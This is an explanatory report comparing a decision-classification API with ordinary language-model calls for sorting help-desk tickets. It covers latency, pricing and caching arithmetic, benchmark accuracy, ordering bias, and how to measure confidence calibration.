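The objection matters less for OpenAI, which openly offers the API for classifying inputs. It also suggests that a help desk should consider training its own small classifier, which Jevals ranks as the fastest and cheapest option. A company with four teams that rarely change and years of correctly sorted tickets already has the labelled examples it needs.

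## How much faster and cheaper is it than an ordinary language model call?

The Decisions API is probably four to ten times faster than an ordinary call to GPT-6 Luna, the model it runs on. It may save anywhere from almost nothing to about 80% of the cost, depending on how much text the ordinary call would have generated. Two customers reported larger gains (40 times the speed and a 90% lower cost), but one was comparing the API with frontier models and the other with an unnamed earlier system.

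### OpenAI's own speed claims

杨 reported that OpenAI, at its developer day on 29 September, said the API returned an answer in about 150 milliseconds, roughly ten times faster than GPT‑6 Luna through the ordinary API. This implies that the ordinary call took about 1.5 seconds. By 22 October, OpenAI was writing "up to 10x faster than GPT‑6 Luna through the Responses API", so the tenfold figure is the best case.

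The speed of an ordinary Luna call depends on how much reasoning Luna generates before it answers, which can be a lot or none. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average of 11.34 seconds per task on a set of decision tasks, with Luna at its "Max" setting. That is about 75 times as long as 150 milliseconds, so OpenAI presumably used a much lower reasoning setting, or much easier questions, for its own comparison.

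A developer who has already switched off reasoning and asks Luna for a single letter should expect much less than a tenfold gain, because Luna already generates very little text.

### What customers measured

OpenAI's October announcement included results from several customers, which *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* reproduces. Four of them compared the API with a model or system that they could have used instead:

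| Customer | Task | Speed | Cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog (software monitoring) | Scoring the risk of commands written by an agent | 40 times faster at p95 | Not given | "Available frontier models" |
| Sierra (customer-service agents) | Not given | About 3 times faster, p95 under 280 ms | 90% lower per call | Its previous approach |
| Ramp (company cards and expenses) | Matching AI spending to the work it paid for | 4 times faster | 30% lower | GPT-6 Luna |
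| Box (file storage) | Choosing the next step for a document | About 5 times faster | Not given | The Responses API, model not named |

Ramp's result is the most useful because it compares the API with ordinary calls to the same underlying model. Box may have done the same, but it names only the Responses API in its statement, and that API also serves OpenAI's larger models. Box tested 30 certificates of insurance, documents showing that a company has cover. Thirty cases can give a fair idea of the typical speed, but the p95 would depend on the slowest one or two.

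Datadog's figure is the most impressive but gives the least information about the API itself, because it compares the API with frontier models, the most capable ones available, which are usually large and slow. If Datadog had the same p95 as Sierra, 280 milliseconds, the frontier models' p95 would have been about 11 seconds. Datadog could probably have got part of that improvement by switching to ordinary Luna.

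The result still matters for Datadog's product. Its agent writes commands to repair a customer's systems, and the API scores each command's risk before the agent runs it. Every check delays the repair, and an 11-second delay before each command would be hard to accept.

Of the four, only Sierra gives an actual time, a p95 of 280 milliseconds. If its threefold improvement also refers to the p95, its earlier system took 840 milliseconds, which was already fairly quick.

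OpenAI chose these customers for its own announcement, so a company that saw no improvement from the API would not be among them. None of the four gives the length of its inputs, the reasoning setting of the model it compared the API with, or the region its requests came from, and only Box gives a number of cases.

### Independent measurements

Artificial Analysis's article of 8 November gives times for several decision models, but not for the Decisions API. The fastest averaged 56 milliseconds per task, TypeSafe's Jev took 92, and the highest-scoring decision model took 275, so OpenAI's figure of 150 milliseconds is plausible for this kind of product. The next version of the ranking, v2.1, includes OpenAI in its charts, so Artificial Analysis is the place to look for a current independent figure.

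Benchmark Heaven timed Jev in September from a server in Germany and got a median response time of 0.65 seconds, about seven times Artificial Analysis's figure. The two firms used different versions of Jev and different questions, but distance may explain much of the gap. Benchmark Heaven's 95th-percentile response time was 0.72 seconds, only slightly above the median, which suggests a delay on every request rather than occasional congestion.

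Distance slows a service this fast proportionally more than it slows a slower one. A round trip between Germany and California takes about 150 milliseconds, which would double the wait for a 150-millisecond answer but add only 10% to an ordinary 1.5-second call. Opening a new secure connection adds at least two more round trips, which a program can avoid by keeping its connection open between requests.

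A tenfold speedup on the server can therefore be much smaller for the customer. Adding one network round trip to each call brings the times to 300 milliseconds and 1.65 seconds, a 5.5-fold speedup. A help desk can measure its own speedup by timing a few hundred of its tickets from its own servers.

### What OpenAI charges

The Decisions API costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.01 per million cached input tokens, and there is no charge for output.

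GPT-6 Luna costs the same as the Decisions API for input tokens, but its output tokens cost $0.50 per million. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported those prices on the day Luna came out, and they match OpenAI's own price list. *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI*, a model directory, lists the two services together and leaves the output price blank for the Decisions API.

At these standard prices, any saving over Luna has to come from output the model no longer writes or from a shorter input. OpenAI bills a reasoning model's working as output tokens even when the developer never sees it, so a one-word answer can cost as much as a long paragraph.

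OpenAI's price list includes a 10% surcharge for keeping computation in one region on eligible models released since 5 March 2026. If the surcharge applies to the Decisions API, a $40 bill would become $44.

### The bill for a million tickets

Suppose the help desk sorts a million tickets, and each request has 300 input tokens for the ticket and 100 for the question with its options. Those 400 million input tokens cost $40 through either service.

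The Decisions API adds no further charge, so the total stays at $40. If ordinary Luna writes a 10-token answer to each ticket, the 10 million output tokens add $5, for a total of $45. If it writes 300 tokens per ticket, because it reasons briefly or explains its choice, they add $150, for a total of $190. The API saves 11% compared with the short answers and 79% compared with the longer ones.

An output token costs five times as much as an input token, so there is a simple formula for the saving. If an ordinary call reads *r* tokens and writes *w*, and the Decisions API reads the same *r* tokens, then:

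saving = 5w / (r + 5w)

Ramp's 30% fits this well. It corresponds to the model writing about one token for every twelve it read, whatever the length of Ramp's inputs. For a 400-token input, that would be about 34 output tokens, enough for a short structured answer.

This also explains how Ramp could get answers four times faster but cut its bill by only 30%. Those 34 output tokens would account for 30% of the bill but probably most of the wait, because the model generates them one at a time.

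Sierra's 90% saving is harder to explain if it switched from Luna. Each 400-token input would need a 720-token answer, and Luna would have to generate more than 850 tokens a second to finish within 840 milliseconds. Sierra was more likely using a more expensive model with short answers. For example, GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's mid-priced model, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Sorting the same million tickets with 10-token answers would cost $900 on Sol, so the Decisions API would save about 96%. Most of that saving would come from moving to a smaller model, since ordinary Luna would cost $45 and save 95%.

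Artificial Analysis's tests allow a rough check with longer inputs. Luna at its Max setting cost $1,530 per million tasks. Judging by what other decision models cost in the same tests, the average task had about 3,400 input tokens. At OpenAI's prices that is $340 per million tasks, so the Decisions API would save about 78% if it counted tokens similarly. The remaining $1,190 of Luna's cost would pay for about 2,400 output tokens per task, presumably nearly all for reasoning.

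Ordinary Luna can be cheaper for work that can wait. Flex, a slower service, halves Luna's price, according to a later OpenAI price list. At that rate, a million tickets with 10-token answers would cost $22.50, compared with $40 on the Decisions API. Luna on Flex stays cheaper until its answers reach 80 tokens. OpenAI is winding Flex down, but its Batch service, which returns results within a day, offers the same discount. The October announcement includes no half-price rate for the Decisions API. A company that re-sorts its old tickets overnight therefore has reason to compare both, unless it needs the Decisions API's probabilities.

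The savings are also small. A help desk with 10,000 tickets a month would save at most $1.50 a month in the 300-token example, which wouldn't pay for the programmer's time to switch. For a company of that size, the reasons to use the API are speed and the probability that comes with each answer. Cost matters more to a company that makes hundreds of millions of decisions, or that now uses a frontier model to make them.

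### When the same context comes up again

Caching can cut the bill by more than the lack of output does. Suppose the refund policy that the help desk sends with every ticket is 2,000 tokens long. Each request then has 2,400 input tokens, and a million requests cost $240 without caching. With caching, the policy costs $20 instead of $200. The ticket and question still cost $40, so the bill falls to $60.

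Ordinary Luna has the same caching discount, so caching isn't a reason to choose the Decisions API over it. It does change the percentage saved:

| A million tickets | Decisions API | Luna, 10 output tokens | Luna, 300 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket and question only | $40 | $45 | $190 |
| With refund policy, no caching | $240 | $245 | $390 |
| With refund policy, cached | $60 | $65 | $210 |

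With a long policy and no caching, the Decisions API costs only 2% less than ordinary calls with short answers, because the $5 saving is the same as before but the total bill is much larger.

The discount depends on several conditions, which OpenAI has set out for its ordinary models and which may differ in places for the Decisions API. Requests have to share a prefix, meaning that the repeated material comes first, according to OpenAI's caching guide. The help desk should therefore put the policy before the ticket. Otherwise, every request begins differently and OpenAI can't reuse its earlier work on the policy.

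The shared beginning also has to match exactly and be at least 1,024 tokens long, according to the *OpenAI Prompt Caching Billing Guide*, the reseller APIYI's summary of the rules in June 2026. Putting the current date at the top of the policy would start a new cache entry each day. A 600-token policy is too short to cache, so it adds $60 to the cost of a million tickets, while a 1,100-token policy adds only $11. A company whose policy is just under the minimum could therefore save money by adding a few worked examples.

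The cache expires. *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a post that gives the retention time for the previous generation of models as 30 minutes. OpenAI's later price list has separate prices for 30-minute and 12-hour storage. A help desk that gets a million tickets a month, or about 23 a minute, would keep its policy in the cache with either option. One that gets a ticket every hour would need the 12-hour storage.

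OpenAI also charges ordinary Luna customers $0.125 per million tokens to write to the cache, a quarter more than the normal input price. APIYI's guide describes this step as free, but it covers older models. The October announcement lists no such charge for the Decisions API. Even if it applied, writing the 2,000-token policy to the cache every half hour for a month would cost about 36 cents.

Caching every new ticket would cost more, since most won't appear in a later call. In an ordinary call, a developer can avoid this by marking where the reusable part ends. OpenAI then charges only the normal input rate for everything after that point.

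### Several questions about one document

Suppose the help desk asks its three questions about refund, team and severity in one request, and each question takes 100 tokens. If the API charges for the 300-token ticket only once, each request is billed for 600 tokens, and a million tickets cost $60. Asking the questions in three separate requests would bring the total to 1,200 tokens per ticket, or $120 for a million tickets.

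Artificial Analysis found that suppliers of most decision models charge for a document once per request, but that some charge for it again with every question, even when the questions are in one request. In one of its tests, with 15 questions per document, charging once came to about 9,000 input tokens and charging with every question came to about 63,000. The second total is about seven times the first, rather than fifteen, because both methods count the wording of each question only once.

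OpenAI says it charges for input tokens but doesn't explain how it counts them when several questions share a context. The request contains the context only once, so OpenAI probably charges for it once. A developer can check by sending a long document with one question, then with ten, and comparing the token counts on the bill. If the count rises only by the length of the nine added questions, OpenAI is charging for the document once.

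This matters most for long documents. *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* lists a context window of 1.05 million tokens for the Decisions API, enough for a thousand-page contract of about 600,000 tokens. Reading that contract once would cost six cents, or twelve if OpenAI applies the higher long-context rate it charges ordinary Luna customers. Without caching, asking 50 questions about the contract in separate requests would cost $3, or $6 at the higher rate.

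Each additional 100-token question adds $10 per million tickets, so a full list of 400 would cost about $4,000, a hundred times as much as asking one. Asking every follow-up question in advance is usually worth the cost when there are only a handful. When there are hundreds, it is cheaper to first ask which team should have the ticket and then send only the questions that apply.

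## Does it give up accuracy against an ordinary language model?

The Decisions API gives up very little accuracy on simple sorting and checking. In a test on customer calls, it was about as accurate as ordinary GPT-6 Luna. It loses much more on questions that Luna answers better after writing out its reasoning. In a test on scientific data, a small amount of reasoning made Luna 15 to 28 percentage points more accurate than the API.

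### How the Decision Index scores an answer

The broadest comparison of decision models with ordinary language models is the Decision Index from Artificial Analysis. Its second version, published on 8 November, combines six tests:

| Test | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Paperclip | 30% | Five decisions about a document, such as a résumé or invoice, and ten facts to find in it |
| EvalSafe-O*NET-AA | 15% | Judgements about workplace documents |
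| AA-Omniscience-Decision | 15% | Factual knowledge, with an "I don't know" option |
| HLE-MultiChoice | 15% | Very hard academic questions, with an option to decline |
| AA-Symmetry | 15% | Consistency across different wordings of the same question |
| When2Call | 10% | Whether an agent should use a software tool |

All but AA-Symmetry use a measure called the Decision Score, which depends on both the answer and the model's confidence in it. For each question, the score is:

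50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with p = 0.9 scores 99.5 if right and 9.5 if wrong.

The formula averages the score over every threshold a company might choose. Suppose a right answer earns 100 points, a wrong one earns none, and passing the question to a person earns something in between. The more passing earns, the higher the threshold should be; at a threshold of 0.8, it earns 80 points. A model that is 90% confident answers at every threshold up to 0.9, which adds 90 points to its average if it is right and none if it is wrong. Over the remaining tenth of the scale it passes the question on, earning 95 points on average, which adds 9.5. Its final score is 99.5 if it is right and 9.5 if it is wrong.

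The squared part of the formula, (p − c)², is the basis of the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. At a stated probability of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. Over a whole test, the Decision Score equals 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score).

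Calibration can therefore make up for lower accuracy. On AA-Paperclip, Cloudflare's decision model Clef got 36% of documents fully right and a rival, Celeris, got 24%, but both scored 54.5 points because Celeris had a better Brier score (0.15, against 0.27 for Clef).

On the whole index, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 77 and GPT-6 Luna scored 76, both at their maximum reasoning settings. The best decision model, Drex Max v1.1 from Nace AI, scored 73. That is three points below Luna, a small gap given that Luna cost 15 times as much per task and took about 40 times as long. Artificial Analysis's article on these results doesn't mention OpenAI's API, so the results only indicate how much accuracy good decision models give up in general.

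### A small gap per answer can be a large gap per document

The gap was much wider on AA-Paperclip, where a document counts as correct only if all 15 answers are right. Luna got 86% of documents correct and Drex got 63%, although Drex got 97% of the individual answers right.

If mistakes are independent, the chance of getting 15 answers in a row right is about 63% at 97% accuracy per answer and 86% at 99%. A difference of two percentage points per answer therefore becomes a difference of 23 points per document. Haiku got 99% of single answers right and passed 92% of documents, slightly more than the predicted 86%. Its unrounded accuracy may be closer to 99.5%, or its mistakes may cluster in the same documents.

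Drex was much better at finding facts than at making decisions. It found all ten facts in 88% of documents but made all five decisions correctly in only 71%. Again assuming independent mistakes, it got about 98.7% of facts and 93% of decisions right, so a decision was about five times as likely to be wrong as a fact. Copying an invoice number takes little thought, whereas deciding whether a résumé meets a list of job requirements can take several steps.

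If each of the help desk's three answers about a ticket is right 97% of the time, all three are right on about 91% of tickets. If each is right 99% of the time, that rises to about 97%. The combined figure only matters if one action depends on all three answers. A wrong severity rating, for example, doesn't stop a ticket from reaching the right team.

### Where OpenAI's API ranks

OpenAI's API came 11th and Jev 2nd on the first version of the Decision Index, according to 智东西's October article. That version gave half its weight to factual knowledge and hard academic questions, which matter little when the answer is already in a customer's ticket. On AIMultiple's System One Index, OpenAI's API came 14th and Jev 7th.

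The current leaderboard, v2.1, uses the same weights as v2. The OpenAI entry in Artificial Analysis's charts is apparently the Decisions API, because the charts leave out ordinary language models unless a reader adds them.

A rank is also weak evidence about accuracy. In v2 the top three decision models were within one point of each other, so a model could drop several places without becoming noticeably worse. A Luna customer would want to know how accuracy changes after switching from ordinary calls, and neither October ranking measures that.

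### The API against Luna on real customer calls

Dialpad, which sells phone and contact-centre software, made that comparison. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*, tested nine decision models and thirteen ordinary language models on the company's own data. Six of the tasks were classification, with no training examples:

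| Task | Decisions API | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of a call (30 labels) | 54.6% | 51.1% |
| Reason for a call (30 labels) | 80.3% | 76.9% |
| Did the call meet a quality standard? (yes/no) | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| Did the agent carry out a required step? (yes/no) | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| What the customer wants (4 to 21 options) | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Which help article answers the question (three or none) | 70.5% | 69.9% |
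| Average | 75.9% | 75.6% |

The averages are practically equal, and some of the differences between tasks are probably noise. The "reason for a call" test had only 173 calls, so the API's lead there is about six calls. The most accurate model overall, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 78.6%, less than three points above the API.

This is the closest published test to the help desk's job, and it uses private data that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. It also makes the "comparable accuracy" reported by some customers in OpenAI's October announcement more believable, as their work included similar tasks, such as choosing the next step for a document. But small trials can't establish much. A model that got all 30 documents right in a test the size of Box's could still have a true error rate of almost 10%.

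### What reasoning adds

Laskar and colleagues ran Luna in only one configuration, so their results can't show how much difference reasoning makes. *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* (2026) separates the effect of reasoning from that of the Decisions API by comparing answers to the same questions from the Decisions API, ordinary Luna without reasoning, and ordinary Luna at a low reasoning setting. The questions use tables or plots of optical spectra, which record how light varies with wavelength.

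| Ordinary Luna compared with the API | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 3 points better | No difference |
| Low reasoning | 28 points better | 15 points better |

The API was almost as accurate as Luna when neither could reason, but much less accurate once Luna could write out even a little reasoning. This comparison is the best evidence available because the underlying model and the questions were the same, although help-desk tickets are much easier to read than spectra.

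Low reasoning was also fairly cheap, at roughly $114 per million requests compared with $59 for the API, but it took 3 seconds instead of 0.3. For hard questions where a three-second wait is acceptable, it is worth trying before paying for a larger model.

Results for Jev are similar. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compared it with Luna, with Luna's reasoning switched off, on text-coding tasks from political science. Luna was slightly better at deciding whether tweets were relevant to a topic (91.1% against 89.0%) and level with Jev on two tasks about how texts frame an issue.

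### When none of the options fits

The API's weakest result in Dialpad's tests was on customer requests that matched none of the listed options. These made up 144 of the 762 cases about what the customer wants. The API correctly chose "no intent" for only 25% of them, while ordinary Luna did so for 57%. On the other 618 cases the API was slightly better, at 89.8% against 87.5%, so its whole deficit on that task came from assigning listed options to requests that matched none.

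Most decision models had this problem, but Google's Gemini-Decision-1 recognised 87% of the unmatched requests. OpenAI's API did better than Luna at recognising when none of three help articles was relevant (60% against 48%), so the weakness depends on the task.

The help desk therefore needs an "other" option, but that may not be enough. If 100 job applications and advertisements arrive among 1,000 tickets, and the API recognises them at the same rate, it will distribute 75 of them among the four teams. The company will also underestimate how many such messages it gets. It could add a separate predicate, "Is this message a request for help with our product?", and check that before using the choice of team. It would need to test on real tickets whether this works better.

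### Does the order or wording change the answer?

A reliable model should give the same answer when a developer reorders the options or rewords the question. The Decisions API did badly when the order changed in one of Dialpad's judging tasks, which asks a model to choose the better of two AI-written summaries or lists of action items. Laskar and colleagues showed each pair once in each order. The API picked whichever response came first both times in 45.6% of pairs, compared with 12.2% for ordinary Luna. It preferred the same response both times in 48.9% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for Luna.

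This also explains most of the API's lower score as a judge. Across all the judging tasks, the API's agreement with two stronger models averaged 0.52, compared with 0.58 for Luna, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. More than three-quarters of that gap came from comparing pairs. When the models graded how well an AI agent had handled a whole support conversation, the API scored slightly higher than Luna. A developer who wants to compare two drafts should therefore have the API rate each one separately, or ask twice with the order reversed and ignore any preference that changes with the order.

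The direction of the bias differs between models, so a correction that suits one model could make another worse. Jev favoured the second response, picking whichever came second in both orders in 24.6% of pairs.

OpenAI's API can also give identical options very different probabilities. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports a gap of 79 percentage points between two copies of the same option, compared with 18 points for Jev. If the help desk had two teams with nearly the same job, the API might give one 0.88 and the other 0.09, which would look like a clear decision.

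The type of question can affect accuracy as much as its wording. hev mind's *OpenAI makes four* (2026), a test from the day after the beta opened, used the API to rank 30 search results by relevance. On a set of scientific claims, asking one choice question with 30 options scored 0.751, where 1 is a perfect top ten. Asking 30 yes/no questions scored 0.681, barely above the original order's 0.667. The choice version matched GPT-5.6 Luna, from the previous generation, used as an ordinary language model. The test also showed that the API returned a probability for each of the 30 options, not only for its pick.

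In both of these studies, the API sometimes refused to answer. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* reports refusals on 11.7% of questions. hev mind's refusals date from the beta, and OpenAI may have reduced them since. A program still needs a rule for handling a ticket when the API returns no decision.

Decision models are often sensitive to how a question is worded. In *Decision model benchmark*, Bennett (2026) compared eight of them for Arize, a company that makes tools for monitoring AI systems. He tested them on detecting false statements in AI answers, grading AI output, and choosing tools for an agent. He found the leading models "closely matched on accuracy", but most of them changed their answers when he worded the question the wrong way. He compared the decision models only with one another, so his test doesn't measure how their accuracy compares with that of ordinary language models.

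Artificial Analysis measures the same weakness with AA-Symmetry, which has 120 questions in 440 variations. Some variations reorder the options, while others swap the labels or negate a yes/no question. A question scores zero if the top answer changes, and otherwise its score falls as the probability of that answer moves. Baseten's Mammoth 27B kept the same answer on 99% of questions, Drex on 91% and Clef on 67%. However, Mammoth did so well partly because it consistently and confidently answered that it didn't know, so consistency is only useful together with accuracy.

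### Which questions lose the most

Jev's accuracy drops sharply on hard decisions. In JevBench, the 534-decision test behind Benchmark Heaven's September ranking, Jev got 100% of the easy decisions right, 99% of the standard ones and 94.5% of those that involved judging an answer, but only 74.1% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, at a low reasoning setting, scored 96.8 for accuracy against Jev's 90.4, but cost about six times as much per decision. The ranking predates OpenAI's API.

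Accuracy also depends on the type of task. In *Decision 1.0* (2026), a report on a family of open decision models, Jev scored 94.5% on reading questions and 89.8% on inference, but 66.4% on composition, which presumably means combining several pieces of information. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that Jev could look up a single log entry perfectly but often failed to combine sixteen.

Medical exam questions often require this kind of combination, because the right answer may depend on a patient's age, symptoms, test results and current medicines. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) gave 1,273 of these questions to 13 decision models and 15 configurations of ordinary language models. OpenAI's API was evidently the best of the decision models, at 89.08%, while the best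 ordinary configuration reached 96.86%. The API made about three and a half times as many mistakes, 139 against 40. Part of the difference may come from model size rather than the lack of reasoning, because the comparison included models other than Luna.

One possible remedy is to have another model write out its reasoning and give that text to the decision model. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) tested this with Jev and found that ordinary Luna at low reasoning was cheaper in all 28 comparisons and at least as accurate in 18 of them. If a question needs written reasoning, it is usually simpler to send it directly to a reasoning model.

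Training may recover some of the loss. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a decision model that learns from the answers of reasoning models, aiming to match their accuracy in a single pass. GLiDE was slightly more accurate than Drex on the Decision Index, but it still trailed Luna, passing only 62% of the AA-Paperclip documents. According to 智东西, OpenAI's head of API product, Nikunj Handa, said the company might later train a model specifically for these tasks.

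For now, the help desk can expect to lose little accuracy when the ticket states the answer fairly directly, as with choosing a team, detecting a refund request or reading an amount from an invoice. It will probably lose more when it asks whether a customer qualifies for compensation under a policy with six conditions, which of two draft replies is better, or what state an account is in after a long series of changes. Ordinary Luna with some reasoning is better suited to those questions, unless the company can split them into simpler ones.

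The company can check this on its own tickets without having staff label all of them. It could run 500 old tickets through both services and have staff check only those where the answers differ, because tickets on which the services agree don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 40, and staff find that Luna was right on 24, the API on 10 and neither on 6. Luna would be ahead by 14 tickets, or 2.8 percentage points. Freyer and colleagues' statistical test similarly uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

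## Can the confidence figure be trusted?

On present evidence, developers can use the Decisions API's confidence figures to rank cases from most to least likely, but shouldn't assume that answers marked 90% are right nine times in ten. In a small test of six decision models, OpenAI's was the best at telling failed conversations from successful ones, but that doesn't establish that its percentages are accurate.

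### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI promotes the API as fast, focused and low-cost, but it doesn't appear to promise that the probabilities are calibrated or to have published a measurement of how far off they are. Its developer guide advises customers to set their thresholds using "labeled examples from your application". This is sound advice, but it leaves customers to check the probabilities themselves. *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai* (Levin, 2026) starts from that advice and is a tutorial on following it inside a database.

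TypeSafe promises more, advertising "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" with every answer from Jev, according to *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026). Islam, a data engineer at Verne, points out that TypeSafe's launch post uses the predictions of the largest outside models as its reference. If those models are overconfident, a model that matches them perfectly will be too.

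### How to measure calibration

Suppose the help desk runs 1,000 old tickets through a decision model and already knows which team each one belonged to. It puts answers with similar probabilities into groups, then compares the average probability in each group with the share of answers that were right. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Stated probability | Tickets | Average stated | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of tickets |
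|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.006 |

The last column adds up to 0.056. This is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

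ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, n is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of those in group m that were right, and confₘ is the group's average stated probability. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

In the example, the model is overconfident in every group, so the ECE equals the difference between its average confidence (88.2%) and its accuracy (82.6%). If it were overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others, the errors would partly cancel in that difference but not in the ECE.

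ECE can be low even when some groups have large errors. The bottom three groups are each off by 15 points, but they contain only a fifth of the tickets, so they add little to the total. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap, 0.15 here. A company that cares about doubtful tickets should look at the whole table.

The ECE also depends on how many groups the tester uses, and there is no agreed number. Small groups also produce gaps by chance. In a group of ten answers given at 80% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy would differ from 80% by about ten points on average.

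For a predicate, the figure should match how often the condition is true. Of the tickets where `refund_wanted` is about 0.2, roughly one in five should be from customers who want a refund.

### Why an accurate model can be overconfident

Training can improve a model's accuracy while making its probabilities worse. Guo and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks, an older design with five layers and a newer one with 110. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence closely matched its accuracy.

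They attribute the overconfidence to the penalty that training minimizes, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the penalty by becoming more confident about them. That confidence carries over to new images, where the network makes more mistakes. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities were getting worse.

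Something similar can happen to language models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy closely after initial training, but much less closely after the further training that turned it into an assistant. GPT-6 Luna has presumably had similar further training. OpenAI may have corrected for the effect in the Decisions API, but customers can't assume it has.

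### Good calibration doesn't mean good separation

Separation is how well a model's scores distinguish positive cases from negative ones. Suppose 30% of the help desk's tickets are refund requests, and a model returns 0.3 for every ticket. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the tickets it scores 0.3 are refund requests. But it has no separation, so it's useless for finding those tickets.

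The manager could still use the 0.3 to plan staffing, since it implies about 3,000 refund requests in the next 10,000 tickets. More generally, ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* argues that a calibrated model reliably estimates average losses or rewards but may not help with individual decisions.

Saha and Husain give an example of the opposite problem. A model might give every failed conversation a 0.40 probability of failure and every successful one 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the usual default of 0.50 would catch no failures. The probabilities are badly calibrated, since every conversation marked 0.40 failed.

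A common measure of separation is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The model that always returns 0.3 has an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing, and the one that returns 0.40 and 0.10 has an AUC of 1, the highest possible.

Whether separation or calibration matters more depends on how the program uses the score. Most applications only compare it with a threshold, as Google PAIR, a research group at Google, explains in its introduction to the subject. Good separation and a well-chosen threshold are enough for that. Calibration matters when the program uses the score in a calculation, such as estimating how many misrouted tickets to expect this month.

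### Six models, 100 conversations

Saha and Husain's test, published on 20 October, is the most direct evidence on how well OpenAI's scores separate cases. They used 100 records of conversations and actions from an AI agent that handles apartment leasing. People had already marked each record as a pass or a failure. Failures included botched bookings and cases where the agent should have handed the customer to a person but didn't.

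Six decision models then estimated the probability that each conversation contained a failure: OpenAI's model, Jev 1.13, Perplexity's Decider 1.1 27B, Cloudflare's Clef Flash, and Liquid's d1 and d1-ultra. All six received the same criteria, though Jev got them in a more structured form.

Saha and Husain judged the models by three measures:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged conversations that really contain a failure.
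- **Recall** is the share of all failures that the model flags.
- **F1** combines the two, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, but usually lowers precision because the model flags more good conversations by mistake.

OpenAI's model separated failures from passes best, and its F1 was higher as a result. Saha and Husain would want at least 80% precision and 80% recall before connecting a model to automatic alerts. OpenAI's model, Perplexity's Decider and Liquid's d1-ultra could meet both minimums at some threshold, but Jev, Clef Flash and the smaller Liquid model could not.

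The separate minimums are useful because models with the same F1 can differ in precision and recall. A model with 80% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 0.80, and so does one with 100% precision that misses a third of all failures.

Next, they tuned each model's threshold for the best F1. Choosing a threshold and measuring it on the same conversations would overstate its performance, so they recommend five-fold cross-validation. This means splitting the 100 conversations into five sets of 20, choosing the threshold on four sets, measuring precision and recall on the fifth, and repeating until each set has been used for measurement once. For the three models that could reach both minimums, they considered only thresholds that reached both on the four training sets, when any existed.

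Tuning the threshold helped Liquid's d1 and Clef Flash more than it helped OpenAI's model and the other two candidates. A developer using OpenAI's API might therefore gain little from moving the threshold away from 0.50, though Saha and Husain warn that even a small shift can affect costs or annoy customers. Tuning requires no new model calls because the program can reuse the saved scores.

They treat calibration as a further step that can make the scores more useful as confidence estimates. Having the best separation or the highest F1 does not mean that 70% of the conversations OpenAI's model marked 0.7 were failures.

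One hundred conversations is also a small sample. If 40 of them were failures and a model caught 32, its recall would be 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. The models close to the 80% line could easily change places on another hundred conversations. Splitting the conversations into ten groups to calculate an ECE would leave an average of ten in each, which is too few to say much about calibration.

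### When a clear "yes" scores below 0.5

Levin's tutorial shows why the default threshold can fail, this time with Google's Gemini-Decision-1. He wrote 20 short support tickets, ten about billing and ten about other things, and asked the model whether each was about billing. Eight of the billing tickets scored between 0.77 and 0.98, but the other two scored 0.415 and 0.406. In one, a customer had reached the plan's seat limit and asked what would happen to the extra users. In the other, a finance team needed last year's statements for an audit.

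A program with a threshold of 0.5 would miss both tickets, for a recall of 80%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch all ten. The low scores are understandable, since a question about seats could be about either money or access. Levin had given the model a definition of billing that covered charges, invoices, payments and refunds, but not plan limits. Changing that definition might work better than lowering the threshold.

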